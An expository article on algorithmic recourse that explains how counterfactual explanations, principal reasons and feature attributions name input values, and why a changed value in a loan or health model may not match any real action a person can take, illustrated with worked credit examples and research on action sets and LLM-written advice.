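# Why a changed input value may not be something a person can do: features and real-world actions in algorithmic explanations

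## How decisions are explained by naming input values

Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who receives a loan, a job interview, a policy or a public service. When a person is refused, the explanation often names a few of the model's inputs, such as income or time in the current job, and sometimes gives the value that would have changed the decision. An input value is an entry in a record, and changing that entry is not a description of a real-world action, though someone told that a higher income would have brought approval will naturally conclude that she should raise her income. Most of the examples come from lending, because United States law has entitled refused applicants to reasons since the 1970s.

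### Features, scores and thresholds

A feature is one input variable of a decision model, such as salary. The decision subject is the person the model decides about. A typical credit model combines the features into a single number, the score, and the lender approves applicants whose score reaches a threshold and refuses the rest. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) stress that predicting and deciding are separate steps. A lender may grant credit to someone with a fairly high estimated risk of default if the interest rate is high enough, and moving the threshold changes decisions without changing any prediction.

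Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a loan rule small enough to check by hand. It has two features, annual salary *s* and bank balance *b*, both in dollars:

$$\text{score} = s + 5b, \qquad \text{approve if } \text{score} \ge 225{,}000.$$

The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender's rule counts a dollar in the bank five times as much as a dollar of salary, so her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000. This is 25,000 too low, and the lender refuses her. The rule contains nothing about how she got either sum or how she might increase it.

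Real models are rarely this easy to read. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from only three features, and even that network had 941 weights. Reading those weights out to a student would not be useful, which is why explanations that refer only to the model's inputs are appealing.

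### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. Wachter and colleagues illustrate it with a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan on £45,000. (Martens and Provost had used the idea in 2014 to explain how software classifies documents.) For the applicant with the $75,000 salary, two such statements come to mind:

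- Had your salary been $100,000, the lender would have approved the loan.
- Had your bank balance been $30,000, the lender would have approved the loan.

Each explanation changes one feature and keeps the other fixed, because Wachter and colleagues require in their definition that "all other variables had remained constant".

Both statements are true, and so are countless others. A salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000 also scores exactly 225,000, as does every other pair on the line *s* + 5*b* = 225,000. Any method for producing explanations has to choose among them, and the usual choice is the nearest input that receives a different decision:

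$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x'} \ \mathrm{dist}(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') \neq h(x).$$

Here *x* is the applicant's actual pair of values, *x′* is a hypothetical pair, *h* gives the decision, and dist measures how far apart two pairs lie. Karimi and colleagues write the problem in this form, with an optional extra condition that *x′* be plausible, meaning a combination of values likely among real people. Wachter and colleagues solve a close relative of it:

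$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \ \lambda \, \big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term penalises a hypothetical input *x′* whose score *f*(*x′*) misses the target *y′*, and *d* penalises distance from the real person's input values. Raising λ step by step forces the score towards the target. Standard optimisation software can do this even for large networks.

Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the total change in dollars, the $30,000 balance is nearest, since it is $5,000 away and the $100,000 salary is $25,000 away. Straight-line distance instead favors changing both features, to a salary of about $75,962 and a balance of about $29,808. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people's values typically lie from the median. A given change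 then counts for less in a feature that varies a lot, and the search tends to alter only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the typical deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $3,000 for balances. The salary change now has length 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25 and the balance change has length 5,000 / 3,000, or about 1.67, so the nearest counterfactual is the higher salary. The applicant and the rule are the same, but the explanation now names her salary instead of her balance because of how much other people's finances vary. The calculation doesn't use any information about how hard it would be for her to save $5,000 or to earn $25,000 more.

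Wachter and colleagues meant these statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to succeed next time. When someone contests a decision, it hardly matters whether the change is something they could do themselves. If the applicant really had $30,000 in the bank and a clerk mistyped the figure, the counterfactual shows her that the error led to the refusal, and she only needs to have the record corrected. Whether a person can make the change matters more when the counterfactual serves as advice. Wachter and colleagues concede that the most helpful counterfactual may depend on whether a person can alter the variable, and that a single one may point to data she cannot alter, so they propose offering several different ones. They also concede that the method treats features as independent, although a higher salary, for example, may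 well bring higher savings.

### Principal reasons

American credit law adopted explanation by features four decades earlier. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, Congress entitled every applicant who faces "adverse action", such as a refusal, to a statement of the specific reasons. The motive was partly educational. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) quote a prediction from the legislative history that rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

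Lawyers call this short list of main factors the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official interpretation of the regulation that implements the act. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. The applicant in the example might therefore receive a letter that lists "income" and "bank balance" without figures.

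The CFPB accepts various methods for picking the reasons a lender gives, and it describes two. Both compare the points an applicant earned on each factor with an average, but they can rank the factors differently, and a lender could defend either order. The first method uses the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people have a mean salary of $80,000 and a mean balance of $29,200. The applicant falls 5,000 points short of them on salary and 5 × 4,200 = 21,000 points short on balance, so her bank balance is listed first. The second method uses the average among all applicants. If their mean salary is $95,000 and their mean balance is $27,000, she falls 20,000 points short on salary and 10,000 on balance, so income is listed first.

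Neither calculation produces the amount she lacks. Barocas and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. Comparing someone with an average identifies the features that counted most heavily against her, including deficits she could never make up, so it serves to justify the decision. A counterfactual identifies near misses, so it looks more like guidance. In their view, both can respect the person's autonomy, and the choice between them often goes undiscussed.

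### Feature attribution

A feature attribution is a score for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. In SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, the contributions add up to the gap between this person's score and the average score. For a rule that only weights and adds, and with features that are independent, each contribution is the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. With the averages just supposed for all applicants, the average score is 230,000. The applicant's salary contributes −20,000 and her balance −10,000, which brings her to 200,000. (For such a rule these are the CFPB's shortfalls from the average of all applicants, with the sign reversed.)

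*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which runs the model being explained on many altered copies of the input. It then fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the simple model's weights as the explanation.

The feature to change is not always the one with the most damaging contribution, even under the loan rule. If the average balance were $20,000 instead of $27,000, the applicant's own $25,000 would count in her favour, contributing +25,000, but another $5,000 in the account would still get her the loan.

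Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that the mismatch can run the other way as well. They take three yes-or-no features, all present, a threshold of 1, and the score

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3,$$

which comes to 22. SHAP assigns 10 to *A*₃ and 6 to each of the others. But remove *A*₃ and the score is still 2, comfortably over the threshold. The feature with the largest attribution has no effect on the decision.

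Computing attributions for the decision instead of the score correctly gives *A*₃ a value of zero, but another ambiguity remains. SHAP gives *A*₁ and *A*₂ one half each, whether a yes requires only one of them or both. If either is enough, the decision changes only when both are lost, whereas if both are required, losing one changes it. According to the paper, attributions were never meant to provide this information, but a person who wants a different decision needs it.

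### Recourse

Recourse is a person's ability to get the decision they want from a model through their own actions. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) argued in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that machine learning should study recourse in its own right. They also argued that transparency alone does not guarantee recourse, because someone can know every weight in a model and still have no way to get the decision they want.

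An unrestricted search for the nearest counterfactual does not guarantee a change that the person can make. When Wachter and colleagues ran such a search on a network that predicts law students' grades, it found that one black student would have had an average predicted score if the student had a higher entrance-exam mark and were white. This result is valuable as evidence that the network depends on race, but it is useless as advice because the student cannot change race.

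Ustun and colleagues therefore changed the problem. In place of a distance they put a cost, and they restricted the search to changes that the person could make:

$$\min_{a} \ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x).$$

The vector *a* lists the change to each feature, and *f* = +1 stands for approval. The action set *A*(*x*) contains the changes that the stated constraints allow for someone who starts from *x*. The constraints can rule out any change in age, let a person gain a doctorate but not lose one, and require a whole number of credit cards. The cost is zero for no change and never falls as a change grows. Whoever runs the analysis chooses the cost function, and Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring changes in percentiles of the population.

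Suppose *A*(*x*) allows the applicant's salary and balance to rise by at most $10,000 each. This rules out the counterfactual with the $100,000 salary. The $30,000 balance is still possible, as is the combination of an $85,000 salary and a $28,000 balance, and the cost function determines which is chosen. If her balance can rise by only $2,000, the best score she can reach is 85,000 + 5 × 27,000 = 220,000, which is too low, so the problem has no solution.

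That empty result is perhaps the most useful part of the reformulation. Ustun and colleagues solve the problem for linear models with integer programming, which either finds the easiest permitted change or proves that none exists. In their experiments, this took under a tenth of a second per person. If a search found nothing but gave no such proof, a permitted change might still exist. The proof depends on the action set, so they advise setting loose limits on features such as income, to avoid concluding that a person has no options only because the analyst's limits were too strict.

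Where solutions exist, their software can list several. In their example, a refused borrower could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. They propose that lenders include such a list with the refusal notices the law already requires.

Ustun and colleagues call the vector *a* an "action", but it is a list of differences between numbers. An action in the ordinary sense is something a person does in the world, such as taking a second job or moving somewhere cheaper, and it may change one feature, several or none. If the analyst has correctly described which differences nobody could bring about, the action set excludes them, but it does not include what a person would do to bring about the rest. Karimi and colleagues complain that counterfactual explanations show people where they need to get to but not how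 to get there.

Barocas and colleagues listed several assumptions behind both counterfactual explanations and principal reasons, the first being that a change in a feature value clearly maps to an action in the real world. Researchers still commonly make this assumption when they describe the field. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), which brings 27 recourse methods into one testing framework, introduces recourse as counterfactual explanations that specify how individuals can modify their features.

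Sometimes a person can make the change that an explanation names. Barocas and colleagues mention a borrower who needs to reduce her total lines of credit and can do so by canceling a card. It is much less clear what she could do to change her salary or length of employment, and she can do nothing to change her age. Anyone using an explanation of this kind therefore has to ask when a changed value corresponds to something the person can do.

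## From a changed value to something a person does

A lender refuses a woman a loan and explains that it would have approved her with an income $4,000 higher. She concludes that she should earn $4,000 more. Written out in full, her reasoning has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The model would accept her record with the higher income in it.
2. Some action of hers would bring about exactly that change.
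3. The action would leave her other features as they were.
4. She can take the action at a cost she finds acceptable.
5. The lender's rule will still hold when she has done it.

Therefore she should take the action.

If the explanation comes from a correct search of the lender's model, the model would accept the changed record. But a single action can change several features, so whether her other features stay the same depends on what she does. How much the change would burden her depends on her circumstances, including what she would give up, such as better health insurance at another employer. The rule also may not last, because lenders retrain their models, partly in response to borrowers who have adapted to the old ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys this cycle.

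The remaining claim is that some action would bring about exactly the change the lender named. It is easy to overlook because "earn more" already sounds like an action.

### One feature, several actions

Income is a single entry in the lender's data, but Barocas and colleagues point out that someone who wants to increase it could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. A new job resets length of employment to zero, while longer hours with the same employer don't affect it. So several actions can produce the same change in one feature, and some of them also change other features.

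Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of income against length of employment, on which a boundary separates the applicants a lender approves from those it refuses. An explanation that names one feature describes a straight move from the applicant's position to the boundary, parallel to one axis. He would need either more income with the same length of employment or longer employment with the same income. Two further points mark where real actions would take him, and each action changes both features. If he finds a better-paid job, his income rises but his length of employment drops, and he ends up on the refused side. If he waits for a raise, his income rises by less than the increase given in the explanation, but his employment has lengthened in the meantime, and he ends up on the approved side.

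A constructed example puts numbers on the graph. Suppose the lender's rule is

$$\text{score} = \text{income in thousands} + 4 \times \text{years employed}, \qquad \text{approve if } \text{score} \ge 70.$$

The woman earns 50 and has been in her job for 4 years, so she scores 50 + 16 = 66. The lender tells her, correctly, that 4 more in income would have brought approval. Here is what happens if she acts in various ways:

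| What she does | Income | Years employed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 4 | 66 | Refused |
| Works longer hours for her present employer and earns 4 more | 54 | 4 | 70 | Approved |
| Takes a new job that pays 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | Refused |
| Waits a year and gets a raise of 1 | 51 | 5 | 71 | Approved |

The new job raises her income by two and a half times the increase she was told to find, but her score falls by 6 because she gains 10 points for income and loses 16 for employment. To pass on her first day, she would need a salary of 70, which is 20 more than she earns now. At a salary of 60, she would have to stay two and a half years before the lender approved her. If she took a job that paid exactly 54, the income the lender named, her score would be 54. She would then be 16 points short of approval, compared with 4 when she started.

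Only working longer hours produces exactly the change in the explanation, which is 4 more in income and nothing else. Waiting a year does not, but it would still work, even without a raise, because the fifth year alone is worth 4 points. By naming only income, the lender invites an action that fails and gives her no reason to think of waiting, which would take very little effort if she can do without the loan for a year.

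The lender may also have an action in mind that the applicant does not. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming, where people change a value without doing what the decision maker hoped for, as a special case of this gap between features and actions. Kehrenberg and colleagues give an example from education, in which a family learns that a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home, and buys books. A household that collected its books over years of reading could have the same number on its record.

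### Features that the explanation leaves out

Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who is told to increase her income and lower her debt, but not that the lender also considers her length of employment. She may then change careers to improve her finances, which would shorten her length of employment and undo her progress. She would probably stay in her job if she knew that the lender counts years of employment.

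Counterfactual explanations and principal reasons both focus on what an applicant lacks, so they tend to leave out what already counts in her favour. In the example, the applicant's four years in her job supply 16 of her 66 points, but the explanation omits them because they are not a shortcoming.

Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their lists of feature changes and suggest two remedies. One is to add a list of undisclosed features that must not change, or must change only in a certain way. The lender in the example would tell the applicant that she needs an income of 54 and must not let her time in the job fall below four years. This would stop her from taking the job that pays 60. It would also discourage her from taking a job that pays 75, even though that job would get her the loan on the first day. She would still not learn that waiting a year is enough.

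The other remedy is a margin. The lender recommends a larger change than is strictly necessary, so that the applicant still passes if a feature she has not been told about gets worse. A small margin is enough for small drifts in a record, but an action that resets a feature to zero can require a large one. A margin of 5 points covers the loss of a year and a quarter of employment, but if the applicant changes jobs she loses all four years. Covering that loss takes a margin of 16 points, which raises the recommended income to 70. Someone with ten years in the same job would need a margin of 40 points. If several undisclosed features could get worse at once, the margin has to cover all of those losses together.

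The list is easier for the applicant, but it reveals more of the model. Ustun and colleagues note that lenders may not want to give out even the shorter lists, for fear that competitors or customers will use them to reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues expect the same resistance to tools that let applicants try out changes, although such tools would let the woman in the example see how a new job would affect her score.

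### When the action seems obvious

Income may be harder to act on than most features. If a lender tells someone that she has too many loans, for example, she can repay one. Barocas and colleagues largely agree, saying that in most of the settings researchers discuss, the values someone is told to change correspond clearly to the actions that would change them.

They reply that the correspondence between a changed value and an action comes from domain knowledge, which the reader of the explanation supplies. People can get from "fewer loans" to "repay a loan" because they know how loans work and roughly how repayment affects a credit record. The decision model does not contain this knowledge, and a program that searches through feature values cannot detect when it is missing. Even the easy case requires some of it, because repaying a loan from a savings account that the lender also counts changes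 two features.

A search guided only by constraints on values can produce changes that are unwise or hard to make exactly, as the lists that Ustun and colleagues generated show. The changes for one 28-year-old borrower include raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The borrower could do this by paying a bill two months late, but no sensible adviser would suggest it. Another entry raises the use of revolving credit from 35.89% to 36.63%. The borrower could charge a little more to a card, but would have trouble hitting such a precise target.

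Other entries depend on somebody else or change the request. An applicant in a German credit dataset gets three options, and two of them require a guarantor, who has to agree. The remaining option is to cut the loan from $7,432 to $912, repay it in 7 months instead of 36, and have a telephone. Filling in a smaller number on the form is certainly something the applicant can do. But Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, separates out the features that encode what a person is asking for, and argues that changing them means asking for something else, which is not recourse. (An applicant who could manage with $912 might disagree.)

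So the objection is right about many individual features. Naming a feature may be enough, but only after someone has checked that it corresponds to an obvious action and that the action does no damage elsewhere.

### Starting from named actions

One can start with a catalogue of actions and work out what each would do to the record, instead of searching for a change in values and hoping that an action fits it. Naggita, Walter and Blum (2025) do this in *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces*. They argue that advice at the level of features is both too specific and hard to carry out. In one of their examples, a person is told to reduce calcium intake from 309 to 113 milligrams, but not what to eat. In another, two applicants for a research job get different instructions because one has three years of coding experience and the other has four. The first is told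 to go from three years to five or more, and the second from four years to five or more, though the same residency programme could be the best step for both.

Their "high-level" actions each have a name, a known cost and a known effect on several features at once. Naggita (2026) gives a fuller account in her thesis, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*. For a model that weights and adds features, the method looks for the cheapest set of actions that together secure approval. In slightly rearranged notation, it solves

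$$\min_{a,\,s} \ \sum_j \mathrm{cost}_j\, a_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^{\top}\Big(x + \sum_j a_j s_j v_j\Big) + b \ \ge\ \delta .$$

The vector *x* is the person's record, *c* holds the model's weights and *b* is a constant that places the threshold at zero. The vector *v*ⱼ lists every change that action *j* makes to the record. The variable *a*ⱼ is 1 if the person takes the action and 0 if not. The sign *s*ⱼ is +1 or −1, so the solver can add a food to a diet or remove it. The small positive number δ puts the result past the threshold rather than exactly on it.

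In the constructed loan example, the new job has the effect (+10, −4), meaning 10 more in income and 4 fewer years of employment. With weights of 1 and 4, it is worth 10 − 16 = −6 points. Waiting a year has the effect (+1, +1) and is worth 5 points, and working longer hours has the effect (+4, 0) and is worth 4. The applicant needs 4 points, so the solver would never recommend the new job on its own, even without a separate list of features that must not change. It would choose between waiting and longer hours by their costs. The method no longer has to assume that everything else stays the same, because *v*ⱼ includes the side effects, but it does need a correct entry for every action.

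In another version, each feature records whether a person meets a yes-or-no requirement, and each action satisfies some of the requirements the person does not yet meet. Someone who meets only the last of five requirements has the record (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and an action that satisfies the first two changes it to (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). The solver searches for the lowest-cost set of actions that satisfies all the missing requirements.

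Naggita tested the numerical version on diet. One dataset held nutrient intake and body measurements for 9,120 people, and a logistic regression classified their waist-to-hip ratios as healthy or unhealthy with 85% accuracy. The actions were 3,901 foods, each with its nutrient content and a cost in money or calories. On average, a recommendation contained 2 actions and changed 16 features. Ustun and colleagues' method, applied to the same people, produced 9 changes to 9 features.

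The comparison of 2 with 9 makes the foods look better than it should, because it counts each change in a feature as one action. Nobody can eat less calcium without changing the rest of their diet, and nine changes in nutrients might take three foods or thirty. The thesis also reports that people "improved" more with named actions (12,765 against about 4,485), but these figures measure the distance between the record before and the record after, which most recourse methods try to keep small. Nobody in the experiment changed their diet, and the outcomes are a classifier's predictions from nutrient profiles, not waist measurements. Naggita warns readers not to use the recommendations for self-treatment.

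A more persuasive result is that each set of foods was the best choice for 27.5 people on average, while each list of feature changes was the best for only one. This fits the example of the residency programme. An adviser can learn to explain 50 common recommendations well, but hardly thousands of unique ones.

Food suits the method unusually well because published tables list its nutrients, and the nutrients add up. There is no such table for taking a second job or moving to a cheaper flat. For a second experiment, on 13,799 people and 16 yes-or-no health features, Naggita generated 100 synthetic actions. The experiment treats all 16 features as actionable, including "NoStroke" and "NoCHD", the absence of a stroke and of coronary heart disease. A synthetic action can switch these from no to yes, but it is hard to think of a real action that would do so for someone who has had a stroke. The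 actions in a catalogue also have to exist in the real world, and the optimisation cannot establish that they do.

Naggita and colleagues also wanted to give advice without solving a new problem for every person and without access to the decision model. They trained neural networks on people's records, each paired with the cheapest set of actions for that person, to predict the set for new people. On the health data, the predictions matched the solver's answers exactly in 98% of cases when the dataset contained only sets of actions that were best for more than 40 people, but in only 70% when rarer sets were included. People in unusual situations are therefore the most likely to get the wrong advice, and they may also have the most trouble working out what to do on their own.

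In these experiments the correct answers came from the solver. In practice they would have to come from records of what had worked, such as a school counsellor's past recommendations to students, and Naggita concedes that such records may be hard to get. Naggita also notes that the exact method needs a linear model, and that the actions are treated as unordered and their effects as certain. The formula therefore doesn't cover someone who has to finish a course before applying for a job, and who may then not get the job.

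Barocas and colleagues had asked for records of this kind, namely long-term data on how earlier applicants reached a favourable decision from various starting points. Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, build a method on a similar idea. They model how users' histories develop over time and then search for a likely course that ends in the desired decision. They assume that a path many people have taken is probably an easy one, so an expert does not have to set the effort of every change by hand. In their experiments, the recommended paths required less effort than those from existing methods. A path that others have followed is better evidence that a change is possible than the distance between two records. But if the histories contain only feature values, they show that people's incomes rose and not whether those people changed jobs or worked longer hours, which is what the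 woman with four years in her job needs to know.

### Steps written by language models

Language models have learned much of the everyday knowledge needed to turn "fewer loans" into "repay a loan", so they are a natural choice for automating that step. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot for people at risk of heart disease. A neural network estimates the risk from health records, and a standard program searches for counterfactuals among the features that a patient can modify. GPT-4-Turbo then turns the result into recommendations, and the patient can reply that a suggestion is impractical and ask for another. Under the guidelines behind the system, fixed rules should catch perverse advice, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less, and a language model should judge whether the recommendations are feasible.

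In the evaluation, 34 participants played patients. They were asked to find out how a sample patient could lower the risk, and 32 succeeded, taking about three minutes on average. Several liked the detail, and one said that the suggestions were "backed by steps that you can actually take". But only about 29% of the less experienced participants used the system's charts to verify the recommendations, compared with 65% of those who had used chatbots before.

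These findings are about using the chatbot. Nobody carried out the steps, so the study does not show whether they would, for instance, change a patient's body mass index by as much as the counterfactual required. The study also had no comparison group that saw plain counterfactuals. Only four people, in an earlier exploratory round, had seen a version without the language model. Bhattacharya and colleagues worry about over-reliance, with reason, because a fluent list of steps looks equally convincing whether or not the steps would work.

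In Tabei's (2026) *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, a language model proposes several sets of changes at a time, and the decision model evaluates every proposal that meets the stated constraints. The next prompt includes records of approvals and rejections, and the search concentrates on promising branches. With 30 calls to the language model, the method found more distinct routes to approval on four datasets than the methods it was compared with. However, these routes are still edits to features, such as a higher income together with a smaller loan. Fields that a proposal does not mention keep their values unless the program calculates them from other fields. In the constructed loan example, the method could propose an income of 54 with four years of employment, and the decision model would confirm it, but the applicant would learn nothing about the new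 job.

The chatbot describes steps but doesn't establish how they would change the features. The search doesn't establish this either, because it describes no steps and shows only how the decision model's output depends on the features.

Language models cannot be relied on to name the right values. Arunkumar tested 20 of them on refusals by exact rule systems, including simplified versions of the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone bars it from admission. The language model truthfully explains that the assets exceed the limit but does not mention the home, so a family that reduces its assets and applies again is still refused.

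The strongest models usually avoid this. In 92% to 99% of the refusals with several reasons, they cited enough features that changing those features could have reversed the decision. With four or more independent reasons, their average was 84%. Weaker models did much worse, and asking three of the small ones exactly what the person should change did not help. Asking for every rule that had caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for each open model that had started below 90%. This resembles the fuller list that Ustun and colleagues suggest for lenders, and it works for a similar reason, because the person learns about a condition that would otherwise have made the attempt fail.

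Naming the right features is easier than giving the right advice. Arunkumar entered the specific changes proposed by the explanations into the application and ran the rules again. When three small models were asked what the person should change, more than 80% of their explanations contained a usable proposal, but only 17% to 21% led to approval. Thirteen models, including two commercial ones, wrote explanations addressed to the applicant, and following their advice exactly led to approval in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Even these figures assume that the applicant can make the change and that nothing else changes as a result. The test only overwrote the values, so it did not cover how a family would give up a home or where the family would live in the meantime.

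## Characteristics that are immutable, changeable or open to action

The action set that Ustun and colleagues introduced limits a search for recourse to changes that a person could make. Let $A_j(x)$ stand for the changes it permits in feature *j* for someone with the record *x*. A feature is immutable if

$$A_j(x) = \{0\},$$

so that the only permitted change is no change at all. It is conditionally immutable if this holds for some people but not for others. With a doctorate, for example, the permitted changes are 0 and +1 for someone who has none, but only 0 for someone who already has one.

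Under this definition, a feature is immutable when the analyst who wrote the action set allows no change in it, whether or not people can change it in real life. Birthplace is immutable because nobody can choose a different one. People do marry and divorce, but Ustun and colleagues give marriage as an example of a feature that an analyst should not consider actionable, so the permitted change is also zero.

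### Features that change only through other features

Karimi and colleagues divide features into three kinds:

- immutable features, such as race;
- mutable but non-actionable features, such as a credit score;
- actionable features, such as a bank balance.

A borrower cannot set her own credit score, because a credit bureau calculates it, but she can probably raise it by paying off a debt.

A borrower cannot set her credit score directly, but unlike her race, it can change when she pays off her debts. If no feature affected any other, the features a person cannot set would be exactly the features that cannot change, and an analyst would need only one list of features to hold fixed. Because features do affect one another, putting the credit score on that list makes the search keep it constant even as the borrower pays off her debts, and the search may then recommend more change than she needs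 to make.

For a mutable but non-actionable feature, Karimi and colleagues forbid only acting on the feature itself. For an immutable feature, they also forbid acting on any of its direct or indirect causes. If someone could act on a cause, the feature would change and so would not be immutable. Their example is that if race is immutable, birthplace must be immutable too. The effects of an immutable feature remain open to action.

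Birthplace is an easy example because nobody can change it anyway. If a feature marked immutable has a cause that is plainly changeable, the analyst has made a mistake somewhere. The rule removes the contradiction by treating the cause as immutable too, although it may be better to accept that the feature can change.

### Kinds of constraint

Most features can change, but only within limits. *Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, including Ustun, 2023) lists the kinds of limits an action set has to express. In the examples below, a prime marks a value after the change.

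| Constraint | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| One-way change | A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one | doctorate′ ≥ doctorate |
| Whole numbers | Nobody can hold half a credit card | cards′ is 0, 1, 2, … |
| Mutually exclusive categories | Nobody is married and single at once | married′ + single′ ≤ 1 |
| Logical implication | Someone without a job works no hours | hours′ ≤ 168 × employed′ |
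| Linked clocks | Two more years of account history make a person at least two years older | age′ − age ≥ history′ − history |

In the logical implication, "employed" is 1 for someone with a job and 0 for anyone else, and 168 is the number of hours in a week. For someone without a job, the right-hand side is zero, so the hours must be zero too.

A program can check one feature at a time when the constraint is that a value can change in only one direction or must be a whole number. The other constraints require it to consider several features together, which the two well-known recourse programs that Kothari and colleagues tested could not do.

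Leaving out these constraints has large effects, even though they seem too obvious to state. Kothari and colleagues tested several programs, including one by Ustun and colleagues, using 5,842 records from a home-equity credit dataset and a logistic regression that refused some of the applicants. When the researchers specified only which features were fixed, which took whole numbers and what range each could cover, Ustun and colleagues' program found a change for 99.9% of the refused applicants. For 95.5% of them, however, the change broke one of the omitted constraints. When the researchers included the one-way constraints, the share who received impossible advice fell to 41.1%.

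The remaining failures came from features that depend on each other. For example, an applicant cannot have unpaid balances on three credit cards while holding only two, but a program that treats the two counts separately can recommend this. Some of this bad advice would also be hard to spot by eye because it changes many features. In a test of the other program, DiCE, with a different model, about 27% of applicants were given changes to five or more features.

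### Age, late payments, family and visas

Between them, researchers have placed age in each of Karimi and colleagues' three categories. Ustun and colleagues treat it as immutable. Karimi and colleagues, in an experiment on a German credit dataset, treat it as actionable but able only to increase. Kothari and colleagues don't allow people to act on age directly, but they raise it whenever a linked duration changes, such as the number of years at the current address. That makes age mutable but non-actionable, although their appendix calls it immutable.

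In Karimi and colleagues' experiment, a 32-year-old man wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classified him as a risky customer. A search that ignored the links between features recommended that he become six years older. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. The repayment period, which they treat as mutable but non-actionable, would then fall to 22 months. By their measure, the second recommendation takes 42% less effort than the first.

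People cannot act on their age directly, but they get older if they postpone an application, so "mutable but non-actionable" seems the best description. Calling age immutable also causes trouble with the rule about causes. Kothari and colleagues' constraint runs from account history to age, and they class it as causal. If an analyst took that literally and also labelled age immutable, the rule would make account history immutable too, and a program could never recommend keeping an account open. Keeping an account open does not make anyone older, since account history and age both increase because time passes.

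A borrower's count of past late payments can always rise, but whether it can fall depends on how the lender defines it. A count covering the last two years falls as old late payments drop out, while a lifetime count never falls. Ustun and colleagues treat the history of overdue payments as immutable in one dataset, but in another they let three counts of late payments move in either direction within a range. As a result, the changes they list for a 28-year-old borrower include reducing the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, which may mean undoing something that has already happened.

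The same list contains the opposite oddity mentioned earlier, an increase from zero to one in the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late. This happens because the model lowers a borrower's score by 0.508 for each payment 30 to 59 days late and by 0.374 for each payment at least 90 days late, but raises it by 0.852 for each payment 60 to 89 days late. Borrowers who pay late once often do so again, so the three counts probably overlap considerably, and a model that weights and adds overlapping features can easily give one of them a weight that makes no sense by itself.

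Ustun and colleagues trained a second model on data that excluded anyone under 35. Its list for the young borrower has a single item, which requires the number of payments 30 to 59 days late to fall to zero and the number 60 to 89 days late to rise. A borrower with one bill already a month overdue could perhaps do both by leaving it unpaid for another month.

A more accurate action set would not remove this advice, because it would let a lifetime count rise but not fall, and a rise is the change that the search returns. Constraints on what is possible exclude only advice that a person cannot follow, so somebody still has to exclude advice that she can follow but shouldn't or, better, repair the model so that following it no longer improves her prediction.

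Marital status and number of dependents raise a different problem, because people can change both. Kothari and colleagues use the number of dependents as their example of immutability, saying that it "should not change". This is a judgment about what a lender may ask, which most people would share, rather than a claim about what an applicant can do. If a search with dependents frozen finds nothing, it shows only that she has no acceptable way to get the loan. Calling these features immutable can also hide useful information. A woman who is about to marry may well want to know how marriage will affect her application, even though no lender should recommend it.

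Residence status is changeable too, but the person does not control the outcome. People do acquire permanent visas and new citizenships, but an authority decides on their applications, often years later. In this respect a visa resembles a credit score, which also depends on an institution's response to what the person does. A visa can also expire against the person's wishes. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) nevertheless lists citizenship as immutable, and both Ustun's and Kothari's groups freeze a feature that records whether someone is a foreign worker. Karimi and colleagues use a visa as a condition for another action, with an example in which a person on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.

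### Who decides what counts as immutable

Usually the analyst decides, and analysts disagree even about the same data. Three of the groups used versions of the German credit dataset:

| Feature | Ustun and colleagues | Karimi and colleagues | Kothari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the loan | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Repayment period | Can change | Changes only as a result of other changes | Fixed |
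| Number of people the applicant supports | Can change | Not used | Fixed |
| Past late or missed payments | Can change | Not used | Fixed |

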